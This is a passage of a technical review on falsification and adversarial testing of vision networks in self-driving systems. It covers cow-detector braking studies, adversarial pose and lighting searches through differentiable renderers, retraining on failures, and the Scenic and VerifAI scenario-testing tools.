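In two large driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. This supports the view that most errors matter little, though the percentages depend on those thresholds. The recordings cannot show how a car would have reacted to its own errors, so Kaul and colleagues suggest using their measures to rank errors for closer study, and say that the measures do not replace tests of the complete loop.

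Tests with a controller in the loop show that short perception errors can lead to collisions. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The danger came from the perception error and the controller together, since a controller that remembered the vehicle might have coped better with the same gap.

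The harm from a perception failure also depends on speed and location. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models accidents with the same probability of perception failure in different situations. At high speed, failures did more harm on open road than at junctions, while at low speed the reverse was true. The network's average error rate would not show this difference.

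### The cow detector

In a second study, Dreossi and colleagues trained their own network to control the brakes of a car in Udacity's self-driving simulator. The car followed a fixed route and only had to stop for cows. The network was small, with eight layers, and labelled each camera picture "cow" or "not cow". They generated 1,000 road pictures, trained the network on 800 and tested it on the other 200, where it reached 95% accuracy.

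They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres to either side, its rotation and the amount of red in its colour. Sampling with either a Halton sequence or a regular grid revealed a cluster of scenes in which the network missed the cow, and sampling with the Halton sequence also revealed an isolated failure. They skipped the analyses with perfect and always-wrong classifiers this time and ran the errors directly in the simulator. The car hit the cow in most of these runs. A detector with 95% test accuracy could therefore still miss the cow throughout an approach, because successive pictures can show the same hard scene. If each picture independently had a 5% chance of error, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about one in ten trillion.

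In the 2018 article, Dreossi and colleagues tried to repair the detector by adding pictures it had misclassified to the training set and retraining it, once with the usual loss and once with a loss described below. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy on the validation pictures, but still let the car hit the obstacle in the scenes that the search had found. The impacts were slower, apparently because the new detectors recognised the obstacle earlier and the car began to brake sooner. They suggested combining retraining with a separate safety monitor that checks the system while it runs.

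This is a fair warning that higher accuracy on known failures may not make the car safe, but it is a weak test of retraining. According to the article, the added pictures were the test pictures that the first network got wrong. At 95% accuracy on 200 pictures, only about ten would have been added to 800. Retraining did improve a detector's accuracy in the same group's work on counterexample-guided data augmentation, which generates many more failures.

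### Training against confident errors

Dreossi and colleagues also tried to change which errors the network makes. A braking system can handle an uncertain "not cow" with caution, for example by slowing down, but a confident one gives it no warning. They therefore trained the cow detector with a version of the hinge loss, which can ignore mild errors:

loss = max(0, k + (highest score of a wrong label) − (score of the correct label))

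With k = 0, the loss is zero whenever the correct label has the highest score. With k = −0.1, it is also zero when a wrong label leads by up to 0.1, so training acts only on errors with a larger lead. Dreossi and colleagues tested the resulting networks on the original test set and on counterexamples they had found for the first cow detector.

| k | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on counterexamples |
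|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

They concluded that penalising confident errors improves accuracy on counterexamples but reduces it on the original set, and called the result preliminary. As k goes from 0 to −0.1, accuracy on the counterexamples rises from 0.11 to 0.89, while accuracy on the original set falls from 0.69 to 0.50. Random guessing between two equally common labels would also score 0.50, so the network that does best on the counterexamples may have stopped distinguishing cows from empty roads.

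The formula shows how this can happen. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, and a score of p for the correct label, the loss is max(0, k + 1 − 2p). A network that gives both labels a score of 0.5 for every picture has a loss of zero for every k in the table, so becoming more accurate would not lower its loss. The article also reports the log-loss, the average of −ln p, which is 0.69 for such a network. All ten reported values are between 0.68 and 0.70, so even the networks with better accuracy gave the two labels nearly equal scores.

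A network could also score 0.89 on the counterexamples without any skill. These are pictures that an earlier network got wrong, and if most of them show a cow it missed, a network that answers "cow" to nearly everything will get most of them right. The set may also contain only nine pictures, because the accuracies are all close to multiples of one ninth. That would fit the estimate of about ten above, and the rise from 0.11 to 0.89 would then mean eight correct answers instead of one. Accuracy on the counterexamples drops to zero at k = −0.01, so not every negative k helps.

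### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may still have missed some between the sampled scenes, like the isolated errors of Inception-v3 and the cow detector. If a thousand independent random scenes produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of scenes fail, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. This bound applies only to the distribution the scenes were drawn from, and it does not carry over directly to Halton or lattice points, which are not independent.

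The boundaries of the region of uncertainty can be wrong too. In the 2017 study they come from simulated runs, so an unrealistic model of the brakes can put dangerous starting conditions outside the region, where the program never searches for errors. Each run in the Simulink study uses a single picture of the obstacle, while a real approach produces a sequence of pictures, and the network may alternate between classifying them correctly and incorrectly.

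A proof of safety, according to Dreossi and colleagues, would need a verifier that proves, rather than tests, that the car is safe in U⁺ with a perfect classifier and in U⁻ with one that is always wrong. It would also need a procedure that checks every scene in the region between them. They left this to future work, along with the combination of cameras, radar and laser scanners that real cars use. Watson, Alur and colleagues later took up the problem of proof in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The two main obstacles they name are the size of the perception networks and changing surroundings that are hard to quantify.

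## Searching pose, lighting and colour through a renderer, 2018 to 2021

In the braking studies, Dreossi and colleagues spread their test scenes evenly over a few parameters, so the network's output on one scene did not affect the choice of the next. From 2018, several groups tried to steer the search. They rendered three-dimensional models of objects, measured how a network's scores changed when they turned an object or altered the light, and used those measurements to pick the next scene. Most of this work concerns component-level errors in single images. It tested networks of the time, such as AlexNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since tested much newer models on unusual poses.

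### Choosing the next scene

Random sampling needs only the network's output and cannot get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, but it does not use earlier results to choose new samples.

A gradient search needs the slope of the loss L for each parameter. One way to get the slope is by finite differences, which means rendering the scene twice with one parameter θᵢ slightly changed:

∂L/∂θᵢ ≈ [ L(θᵢ + h/2) − L(θᵢ − h/2) ] / h

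Suppose the loss is 2.10 when a car stands at an angle of 29.5 degrees and 2.16 when it stands at 30.5 degrees. The slope at 30 degrees is then about 0.06 per degree. This method works with any renderer, and the searcher needs the network's scores but not its weights. The drawback is that every step takes two renders per parameter.

The other way is the chain rule, which follows the effect of a parameter from the scene to the image and from the image to the loss:

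∂L/∂θᵢ = Σₚ (∂L/∂xₚ) · (∂xₚ/∂θᵢ)

The sum runs over all pixel values xₚ. The first factor is the gradient that a pixel attack computes from the network. The second is how much each pixel value changes with the scene parameter, and only a differentiable renderer supplies it. One render and one backward pass through the network and the renderer give the slopes for any number of parameters.

The sum also helps to explain why Zeng and colleagues had less success changing physical parameters than changing pixels. Suppose that raising the sun by one degree brightens one pixel by 2 levels and darkens another by 1 level, and that the loss rises by 0.01 per level in the first pixel and by 0.03 per level in the second. The effects on the loss are +0.02 and −0.03, which mostly cancel, whereas a pixel attack would brighten both pixels, and both changes would raise the loss.

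### Edges and hidden objects

The factor ∂xₚ/∂θᵢ is hard to compute at the outline of an object. A standard renderer divides every surface into triangles and, for each pixel, finds the triangle nearest to the camera at the pixel's centre. If a white car slides sideways across a dark road, a pixel just beyond its edge stays dark until the edge passes the pixel's centre, then jumps to white. The derivative is zero before and after the jump and doesn't exist at the jump. A gradient search that used this derivative would treat the car's outline as fixed.

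A real camera's pixel collects light over a small area. If the car has colour a and covers a share s of the pixel, and the road has colour b, then:

x = a·s + b·(1 − s), so ∂x/∂θ = (a − b) · ∂s/∂θ

(This assumes the two colours stay the same.) The derivative now has a sensible value, but to compute it the renderer must find where the edge crosses the pixel. Averaging the derivatives at many points inside the pixel gives zero, because each point lies on either the car or the road, where the derivative is zero.

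Differentiable renderers handle this in different ways. The Neural Mesh Renderer (2018) replaces the jump with a gradual change of colour, which produces a usable but approximate gradient. Redner, a ray tracer from the same year, takes extra samples along the edges. Liu, Tao and colleagues, who wrote their own renderer for *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, ignored changes in visibility, arguing that an infinitesimal change to the scene doesn't alter which surfaces the camera sees. This is harmless when only the lighting changes, because no edges move, but it rules out a search over pose. They wrote that a later version might make "adversarial poses" possible.

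Finite differences avoid part of the problem. They compare two finished images, so the slope includes the effect of any edge that crossed pixel centres between renders. But no local method helps with an object that is completely hidden. A pedestrian behind a lorry affects no pixels, except perhaps through a shadow or reflection. Without these, all the derivatives for the pedestrian's position are zero, so they give the search no direction for moving the pedestrian into view.

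### Three rules for adapting a pixel attack

With a differentiable renderer, researchers could reuse the attacks that others had developed for pixels. Jain and colleagues give three rules for the conversion:

1. Replace the pixel perturbation δ with the change to the scene, π.
2. Replace the altered image x + δ with the altered scene θ + π.
3. Use the chain rule to compute the gradient of anything that depends on the rendered image, such as the loss.

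For the fast gradient sign method, the rules give:

pixel version: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

semantic version: θ + α · sign(Jᵀ ∇ₓL)

J is the table of all derivatives ∂xₚ/∂θᵢ, and Jᵀ ∇ₓL is the chain-rule sum for all parameters. Each parameter moves up or down by the step size α. The iterative version renders the new scene and repeats the update.

They converted two other attacks in the same way. One takes steps in proportion to the gradient and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The other, named after Carlini and Wagner, balances the size of the change against how far the network is from giving a wrong answer.

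Because angles and surface points have no common scale, Jain and colleagues used a separate α for each. In the main experiment, one step of the sign method turned the viewing angle by 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) and moved points on the object's surface by 0.002 units. Three people had inspected images to find values that kept them looking realistic. The rules also require parameters that the renderer can change gradually.

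### Lighting as 147 numbers

Light reaches an object from all sides, so a full description of the lighting gives a brightness for every direction. Liu and colleagues wrote this as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns on a sphere. The first pattern is uniform, the next three are gradients from one side to the other, and later ones have finer detail. Liu and colleagues used 49 patterns for each of red, green and blue, which makes 147 weights.

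For a matt surface under distant light, the colour of a pixel in one channel is then:

x = ρ · Σₖ Uₖ wₖ(n)

Here ρ is the surface's own colour, Uₖ is the coefficient of pattern k, and wₖ(n) is a weight that depends only on the direction n the surface faces. The derivative with respect to Uₖ is ρ · wₖ(n), so the renderer can compute it exactly. But the picture is simplified, with no shadows or light bouncing between objects.

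The search started from a measured real lighting environment and adjusted the lighting along the gradient until ResNet-101 gave a wrong label, which usually took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. The network had recognised a T-shirt with a score of 86%, but after the search it labelled the shirt a miniskirt (28%, against 21% for T-shirt). It also labelled a street sign a water tower.

The same method can search for lighting that fools the network from several viewpoints by adding up the gradients for all the cameras before changing the coefficients. Liu and colleagues tested the results on views the search had not used. Lighting optimised for one view caused errors in 29.4% of these views, and lighting optimised for five views caused errors in 64.2%. For altered shapes, the rates were only 0.6% and 3.6%. At least on this small test, lighting is therefore a greater concern than shape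 for a moving camera.

Many combinations of the 147 lighting coefficients describe light that does not occur outdoors. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a model of the daytime sky whose only parameters are the haziness of the air, the sun's height and its compass direction. The chain rule then needs one more factor, the derivative of the coefficients with respect to these three parameters. They still found a failure, but said that having so few parameters made the search harder. The possible skies form a three-dimensional surface in the space of all lightings, and the direction in which the loss rises fastest usually points away from that surface. Failures found this way matter more, because a network that fails under an ordinary afternoon sky will fail without anyone projecting coloured light at the object.

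### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed each object's pose but kept its shape and texture. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and selected the 30 best, which matched 30 ImageNet categories relevant to traffic. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and ten were other objects, such as a traffic light and a park bench. To check the renderings, they tested Inception-v3 on 36 ordinary views of each object against a plain background. It labelled 83.2% correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs.

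They then drew poses at random. An object could turn to any angle and stand anywhere in a set range of distances, as long as its centre stayed within the frame. The network labelled a median of 3.09% of poses correctly across the 30 objects. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst of three lighting levels. That difference is large relative to 3.09%, but the network still mislabelled nearly every pose even under the best lighting.

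The 3.09% comes from an extreme range of scenes, in which an upside-down bus counts as much as an upright one and some objects are far from the camera or cut off by the frame. The correct answers clustered at closer distances and at certain angles. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task, so the figure is not an error rate for the road. More seriously, the network made errors with a score of at least 0.7 throughout the range, and no single parameter had a safe region. Across all 30 objects, it gave 797 different wrong labels with that much confidence.

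They next measured how far an object had to move from a pose the network recognised. For each object they took 100 such poses and gave one parameter 100 new random values while holding the others fixed. The table shows medians over the objects.

| Parameter | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Height in the frame | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
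| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the object's box |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (leaning to one side) | 81% | 9.17° |

A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to cause a failure. The nearest failure may be closer, because the test covered only 100 random angles in a full circle, which lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, and failures between them would have been missed.

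### How far the failures transferred

A failure transfers if a second network also gets the scene wrong. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a score of at least 0.9. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%.

These percentages need a comparison before they can count as evidence of a shared weakness. In a separate test, AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 hardly raised AlexNet's error. The wrong labels are slightly better evidence of what the networks had in common. AlexNet repeated Inception-v3's wrong label in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

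The test with YOLOv3 is more informative because this detector had learned from a different set of photographs. It knew the categories of 13 of the objects. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 and correctly labelled 81.0% of those that Inception-v3 had got right. Poses that fooled Inception-v3 were therefore harder for YOLOv3 too. Results varied widely between objects. Among the difficult poses, YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 0.3% and a pair of jeans, which counted as a person, in 69.9%.

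Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 real photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and posed their 3D models to match. The network mislabelled 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs with unusual views, but correctly labelled about 45% of those that matched ordinary-looking photographs. This confirms that strange poses cause errors in real photographs too. Because the network failed on most random renders anyway, the result is weaker evidence that a given rendered failure would recur if the scene were photographed. Later work with the toolkit 3DB took up that question.

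### Gradients against sampling

Alcorn and colleagues compared three search methods on a harder task, getting the network to output one particular wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often and made 50 attempts for each label. Every attempt started from a promising pose among 300 random ones and ran for 100 steps.

| Search | Attempts that reached the chosen label | Score for that label |
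|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Both columns give medians. The result for the differentiable renderer is surprisingly poor, but Alcorn and colleagues warn that it is not directly comparable with the other two, because it came from the Neural Mesh Renderer and the other searches used a standard renderer. They matched the lighting by eye and refined the models by hand, but small differences remained. They still believe that finite differences gave steadier gradients, because preliminary tests of both methods in the differentiable renderer also suggested this. The result counts against one early, approximate gradient, and it would be rash to extend it to differentiable rendering in general.

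The lead of finite differences over random search is also less meaningful than it looks, because finite differences used far more renders. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, so the search had nine numbers to adjust and needed 18 renders for each gradient. Over 100 steps that makes 1,800 renders, against 100 for random search. The choice of labels helped random search, though, since it had already found all of them. It is unclear which method would have done better with an equal number of renders. The standard renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one, so random search could test a great many scenes in the time that one gradient step took on the differentiable one.

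Jain and colleagues used Redner to make a similar comparison on objects in 12 categories from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. The gradient searches could turn the object and slightly shift its surface points, while the sampling methods only turned it. The table shows the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.997 |
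| Carlini-Wagner, semantic version | 0.485 | 0.697 |
| Iterative sign method, semantic version | 0.529 | 0.468 |
| Gradient steps with a limit | 0.657 | 0.612 |
| Random, up to 0.3 radians | 0.830 | 0.749 |
| Halton, up to 0.3 radians | 0.757 | 0.793 |
| Random, up to 0.75 radians | 0.582 | 0.520 |
| Halton, up to 0.75 radians | 0.274 | 0.383 |

The strongest gradient search reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 from 0.986 to 0.485. Halton sampling over the wide range, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 0.274 and also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy the most. Accuracy also varied by category. Under the Carlini-Wagner search, VGG-16 misclassified every bus but still recognised 88% of the aeroplanes.

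How the gradient searches rank against sampling depends on the range sampled. All three beat samples limited to 0.3 radians. But in the VGG-16 test, the sign method took five steps of 0.15 radians, so it could turn an object by up to 0.75 radians, the same limit as the wide samples. The steps were three times as long for ResNet-50. The wide range is therefore the fairer comparison, and sampling did well there.

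The sampling methods and the gradient searches used about the same number of renders per image. The sampling methods tried five scenes and kept the most confident failure, if there was one. The gradient searches ran for five steps, and took more computation because each step needed a backward pass through the renderer as well as a render. Jain and colleagues nevertheless consider sampling to be at a disadvantage, because it takes five samples to obtain one counterexample, whereas a gradient search optimises the example it produces.

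These experiments give little reason to prefer gradients when there are only a few angles to choose. Engstrom and colleagues had likewise found more failures with a grid search than with gradient steps when they rotated photographs. The case for gradients is stronger when there are too many parameters to cover with samples, as with Liu and colleagues' lighting coefficients or the thousands of points on an object's surface. Yet in the VGG-16 test, moving the surface points alone left accuracy at 0.892 under the strongest attack, while changing the angle alone, which involves few parameters and is easy to sample, lowered it to 0.543.

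### A detector in street scenes

Jain and colleagues also attacked SqueezeDet, a detector, in computer-generated street scenes. For this test they used 3D-SDN, a renderer that estimates the scene parameters from a picture and then redraws it with altered values. They measured the detector's performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

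SqueezeDet scored 99.4 on the unaltered scenes. It scored 99.5 when only the cars' colour changed, and no other single change (weather, foliage, position, rotation or body shape) lowered the score below 98.2. Changing position, rotation and shape together lowered it to 65.9. Position had little effect alone but was part of every combination that lowered the score substantially. Engineers often vary one parameter at a time because the results are simple to interpret, but this detector would have passed such a test.

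The result has some weak points. Jain and colleagues kept the original boxes as the correct answers, assuming the cars had moved too little for this to matter. Recall stayed at 100%, so most of the lost points seem to come from false or badly ranked detections rather than missed cars, although one of their example pictures shows a missed car. People rated these images 4.7 out of 10 for realism on average, compared with 6.4 for the images from Redner.

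### Retraining on the failures

Like Dreossi and colleagues before them, several of these groups added the failures they found to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet plus difficult poses of their 30 objects. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Learning how one particular school bus looks from all sides helped very little with another. The one clear gain on new objects was that confident errors fell from 48.2% to 33.3%.

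Jain and colleagues got a better result when they retrained VGG-16 with half of the training images replaced by semantic counterexamples. Training on Carlini-Wagner examples raised accuracy on the counterexamples that had fooled the original network from 0.485 to 0.95, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 0.98. In a stricter test, they ran the search again on the retrained network, and its accuracy was 0.879. Networks trained on one kind of attack also resisted the others.

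Two differences probably explain part of the contrast with Alcorn's results on new objects. Jain and colleagues had 12,843 training images, including more than 5,000 of cars, while Alcorn and colleagues had a single 3D model per category. Jain's group also tested only moderate turns instead of every possible pose. Alcorn and colleagues thought many more 3D objects might help, but they put more hope in networks with some built-in representation of 3D shape.

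Retraining worked less well for ResNet-50. After retraining on examples from the sign method, its accuracy was 0.50 under a new search with the same method and 0.331 under the limited gradient search. The original ResNet-50 had scored 0.468 and 0.612, on a larger set of test images. So retraining gave almost no protection against the first attack and may have made the second more effective. Yet the retrained network classified 94.6% of the old counterexamples correctly, so high accuracy on known failures does not mean that a network will withstand a new search.

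Retraining raised SqueezeDet's score on counterexamples by 7 points to 72.8, but lowered its score on unaltered scenes by almost 15 points to 84.7. The original detector would be the better choice for anyone who expects ordinary scenes to be much more common than difficult ones.

Only Liu and colleagues tested retrained networks on new photographs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and then photographed oranges in a laboratory while a projector threw different patterns of light on them. The ordinary classifier recognised 4.6% of the 500 pictures. Adding 100 rendered images under random lighting to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and choosing the lighting by adversarial search instead raised it to 65.8%. These are averages over five training runs. The search helped, but random lighting alone produced more than half of the improvement,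 and the test was narrow because it used only oranges under projected light.

### Failures inside the training range

Networks may misclassify objects in strange poses because they never saw such poses in training. ImageNet consists of photographs that people chose to take, and people photograph buses upright and from the side. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the training data has no such gaps.

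They rendered about half a million images of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories, 1,000 for each object, and drew the camera and lighting parameters evenly from fixed ranges. The camera had ten parameters, three each for its position, the point it looked at and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. Each scene had one to four lights, each with eleven parameters for position, direction, size and colour. All objects had the same plain material, so a network could not rely on texture or background. Any new scene drawn from the same ranges was therefore the kind of scene the network had been trained on.

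Their search method, CMA-Search, is an evolution strategy and needs no gradients. It tries a batch of scenes near the current one, compares the network's scores, moves towards the scenes on which the network did worst, and adapts the size and direction of its next steps to what worked. Madan and colleagues kept every candidate scene within the training ranges. Their renderer, Redner, can supply gradients, but they had doubts about gradient-based search when there are few parameters. On artificial data, an earlier gradient-based method had found such failures only with more than 60 dimensions.

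Starting from scenes that a ResNet18 classified correctly, the search found a failure nearby in 71% of cases by changing the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the parameters' range. Changing the lights worked in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, did worse. One of them, ViT, failed in 85% of the camera searches and 65% of the lighting searches. Two networks designed to tolerate image shifts still failed in 45% and 53% of the camera searches.

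Unfamiliar poses cannot explain these errors, but the networks often failed even without a search. On random new scenes of objects from their training data, the ResNet18 was 75% accurate and the ViT 58%. If a quarter of all scenes fail, a search will often find a failure near its starting point. The failures also showed no clear pattern across camera positions, so they are hard to describe, unlike the white cars on forest roads in Dreossi and colleagues' tables.

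Madan and colleagues answered the objection about accuracy with a simpler experiment. They generated two classes of random number lists, one with every number between −10 and 10 and the other with every number between 20 and 40. Small networks learned to separate the classes with more than 99% accuracy, but the search still found a failure near almost every correctly classified list until the training set became very large. Increasing the length of the lists from 20 to 100 numbers raised the amount of training data needed to prevent this almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers, ten million examples were not enough.

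Retraining did not help in this setting. The researchers added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training examples of 100 numbers each, and the search still succeeded every time. They consider this unsurprising, because failures from inside the training range only add slightly more data of the same kind. Lists of independent numbers are very different from images, so this result does not contradict the improvement in VGG-16, but it shows that a network can have an excellent average score and still have a failure close to almost every input.

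### From one renderer to another

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, objected that the errors Liu and colleagues found could have come from their custom renderer and not from the altered objects. Xiao and colleagues used a widely available renderer instead and searched over shape, moving the corners of an object's triangles while adding a penalty that keeps neighbouring corners moving together:

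Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

Δvᵢ is the displacement of corner i, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours i and q. Without this term, the search could cover the surface with small spikes.

They attacked DenseNet and Inception-v3 with objects from seven categories, including aeroplanes and bicycles, under 72 combinations of camera and light for each category. The attack had to make the classifier output a chosen label from the other six categories, and on average it succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. The gradients came from the Neural Mesh Renderer, which had performed poorly in Alcorn and colleagues' search over pose. It probably worked better here because the mesh's corners provide thousands of parameters to adjust instead of the six in pose, and because a slight dent changes a surface's shading without moving its outline much. The result is closer to Athalye and colleagues' altered turtle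 than to a bus at an odd angle, because someone would have to manufacture the object.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether such shapes would also fool a network in a photorealistic renderer that provides no gradients. They first rendered the altered shapes there with the same camera and lighting settings. In a second test, they treated those settings as unknown. They estimated the camera's position by matching the object's silhouette in the realistic image, and the lighting by matching the object's brightness and colour. With these estimates, they searched for an altered shape in the differentiable renderer, randomly varying the camera and light so that the shape would not depend on exact values. They then put the shape back into the realistic scene. They report that shapes made this way can fool a network there too.

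Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, did the same with textures. They computed adversarial textures in PyTorch3D, a freely available differentiable renderer, and tested them in the game engine Unity3D, which models materials in more detail. Gradients for the texture are not available in Unity3D, but the classifier's gradients can be computed for the pixels of any image it renders. Meloni and colleagues used these pixel gradients to find the parts of an object to which the classifier was most sensitive, and altered only those parts. The attacks carried over to Unity3D "to a certain extent", so some of the errors depended on the renderer used in the search.

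## Scenario languages and automated falsification, 2018 to 2026

Most searches that used a renderer changed the rotation or lighting of one object at a time. A street contains many objects whose positions depend on one another, and a separate range for each parameter cannot express those dependencies. If a program places a dozen cars on a road at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap, so a search will find failures in scenes that could never occur. From 2018, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a language in which testers can specify which scenes to allow, and a toolkit that searches those scenes for failures.

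### A scene written as a program

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language of the same name. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, so it determines which scenes can occur and how often each kind appears. The program below uses Scenic's syntax to describe a bus parked slightly askew in the evening.

```
param time = (18, 24) * 60
param weather = Uniform('CLEAR', 'RAIN')

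ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
bus = Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing (-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with model BUS
require (distance to bus) <= 30
```

Two numbers in brackets stand for a random value between them. Scenic counts time in minutes after midnight, so the first line draws a time between 6 p.m. and midnight. The second line chooses clear weather or rain with equal probability. "Ego" is the car that carries the camera. The program doesn't specify its position, so Scenic places it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic.

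Next, Scenic picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from the ego car. It places the right-hand side of the bus half a metre to the left of that point and turns the bus by up to 10 degrees from the direction of the road. The program doesn't specify a colour, so Scenic draws one from a default distribution, which Fremont and colleagues based on statistics about real cars. The last line is a hard constraint, so Scenic discards any scene in which the bus is more than 30 metres away.

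The position of the bus depends on its width, which depends on the model. Scenic works out such dependencies and computes the values in a suitable order. By default, it also requires that objects lie inside the permitted area, do not overlap and are visible from the ego car.

A tester can also write a soft constraint, such as "require[0.5]", which Scenic enforces only with the stated probability. Fremont and colleagues intend the condition to be true in at least that share of the scenes. Whether it is depends on how often Scenic makes the random choice to enforce the constraint or not. Suppose the bus is within 30 metres in 20% of scenes generated without the constraint. If Scenic makes this choice once per scene and then retries until it has a valid scene, the condition will be true in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the results. If it made the choice again at every attempt, the share would be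 only 33%, because it would throw away more of the attempts in which it enforced the constraint.

Scenic draws scenes by rejection sampling. It runs the program, checks the constraints and starts again if the scene violates any of them. The scenarios in the paper needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds, but if no scene could satisfy the constraints, the sampling would run forever. To reduce the number of attempts, Scenic first removes places where an object cannot fit. For example, the centre of a bus 2.5 metres wide must be at least 1.25 metres from the edge of the permitted area. In some cases this pruning reduced the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. It doesn't change the distribution of scenes, because Scenic would have rejected the removed positions anyway.

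### Testing and repairing a detector with Scenic

Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as their renderer, with 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather. The game doesn't give other programs access to its map, so they reconstructed the roads from an overhead picture. The reconstruction was imperfect, so they had to manually remove images of cars on pavements.

The detector SqueezeDet, trained on 4,000 images each showing one to four cars, had a precision of 83.1% on general scenes, 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain. Recall stayed between 92% and 95%, so the detector found nearly as many cars at night but reported more boxes that matched no car. Because the midnight scenes differed from the noon scenes in both hour and weather, the test doesn't show which of them lowered precision.

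In another experiment, the researchers trained the detector on 5,000 images from an existing collection, also rendered in the game, and then replaced 250 of them with Scenic scenes of cars that partly hide each other. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on new overlapping scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, recall rose from 65.7% to 67.3%, and results on the original kind of image hardly changed. Precision varied by several points between runs, so a single run might not have shown the improvement.

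Scenic can also help find the cause of a failure. Fremont and colleagues took one image in which the detector reported three cars instead of one. They wrote programs that kept some features of the scene and varied others, then rendered 150 images for each program. A large rise in precision from the original image's 33.3% suggests that the varied feature contributed to the failure.

| What varied | Precision |
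|---|---|
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, staying close, and car model | 58.6% |
| Position and angle, without limits | 67.5% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |

They concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed. Colour may have mattered too. In the last row's images, the car was still close and at the same angle, yet precision was almost as high as on general scenes. Changing a nearby car's model but not its colour helped much less, and none of the programs changed the colour alone.

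Although the cause of the failure was not fully diagnosed, replacing a tenth of the training images with scenes of nearby cars raised precision on general scenes from 82.9% to 87.4%. Recall fell slightly, from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the one failed image instead lowered precision to 78.7%. A program that generated nearby cars only at a shallow viewing angle raised precision to just 84.0%, perhaps because the detector learned too narrow a pattern.

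### Sampler, simulator, monitor, error table

Scenic draws scenes but doesn't look for failures. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, described a toolkit that does. VerifAI repeats four steps:

1. A sampler chooses scene parameters from the semantic space, which the tester defines with a Scenic program or as a set of ranges and lists.
2. A simulator runs the whole system in that scene.
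3. A monitor compares the run with the specification and gives it a score.
4. If the run violates the specification, VerifAI adds the scene's parameters to an error table.

Dreossi and colleagues distinguish passive samplers, which ignore the results of earlier runs, from active ones, which use them. Uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence are passive. Cross-entropy sampling is active and shifts a probability distribution towards the scenes with the worst scores.

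Bayesian optimisation, the other active method, fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of every untested scene and how uncertain that prediction is, and the sampler chooses a scene where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. This takes extra computation at every step, so the method is most useful when each simulation is slow.

The toolkit also includes simulated annealing, which Dreossi and colleagues list as passive, although in its usual form it depends on the scores. It takes random steps and keeps those that lower the score. It sometimes also keeps a step that raises the score, which helps it leave a local minimum. The chance of keeping such a step shrinks as the search continues.

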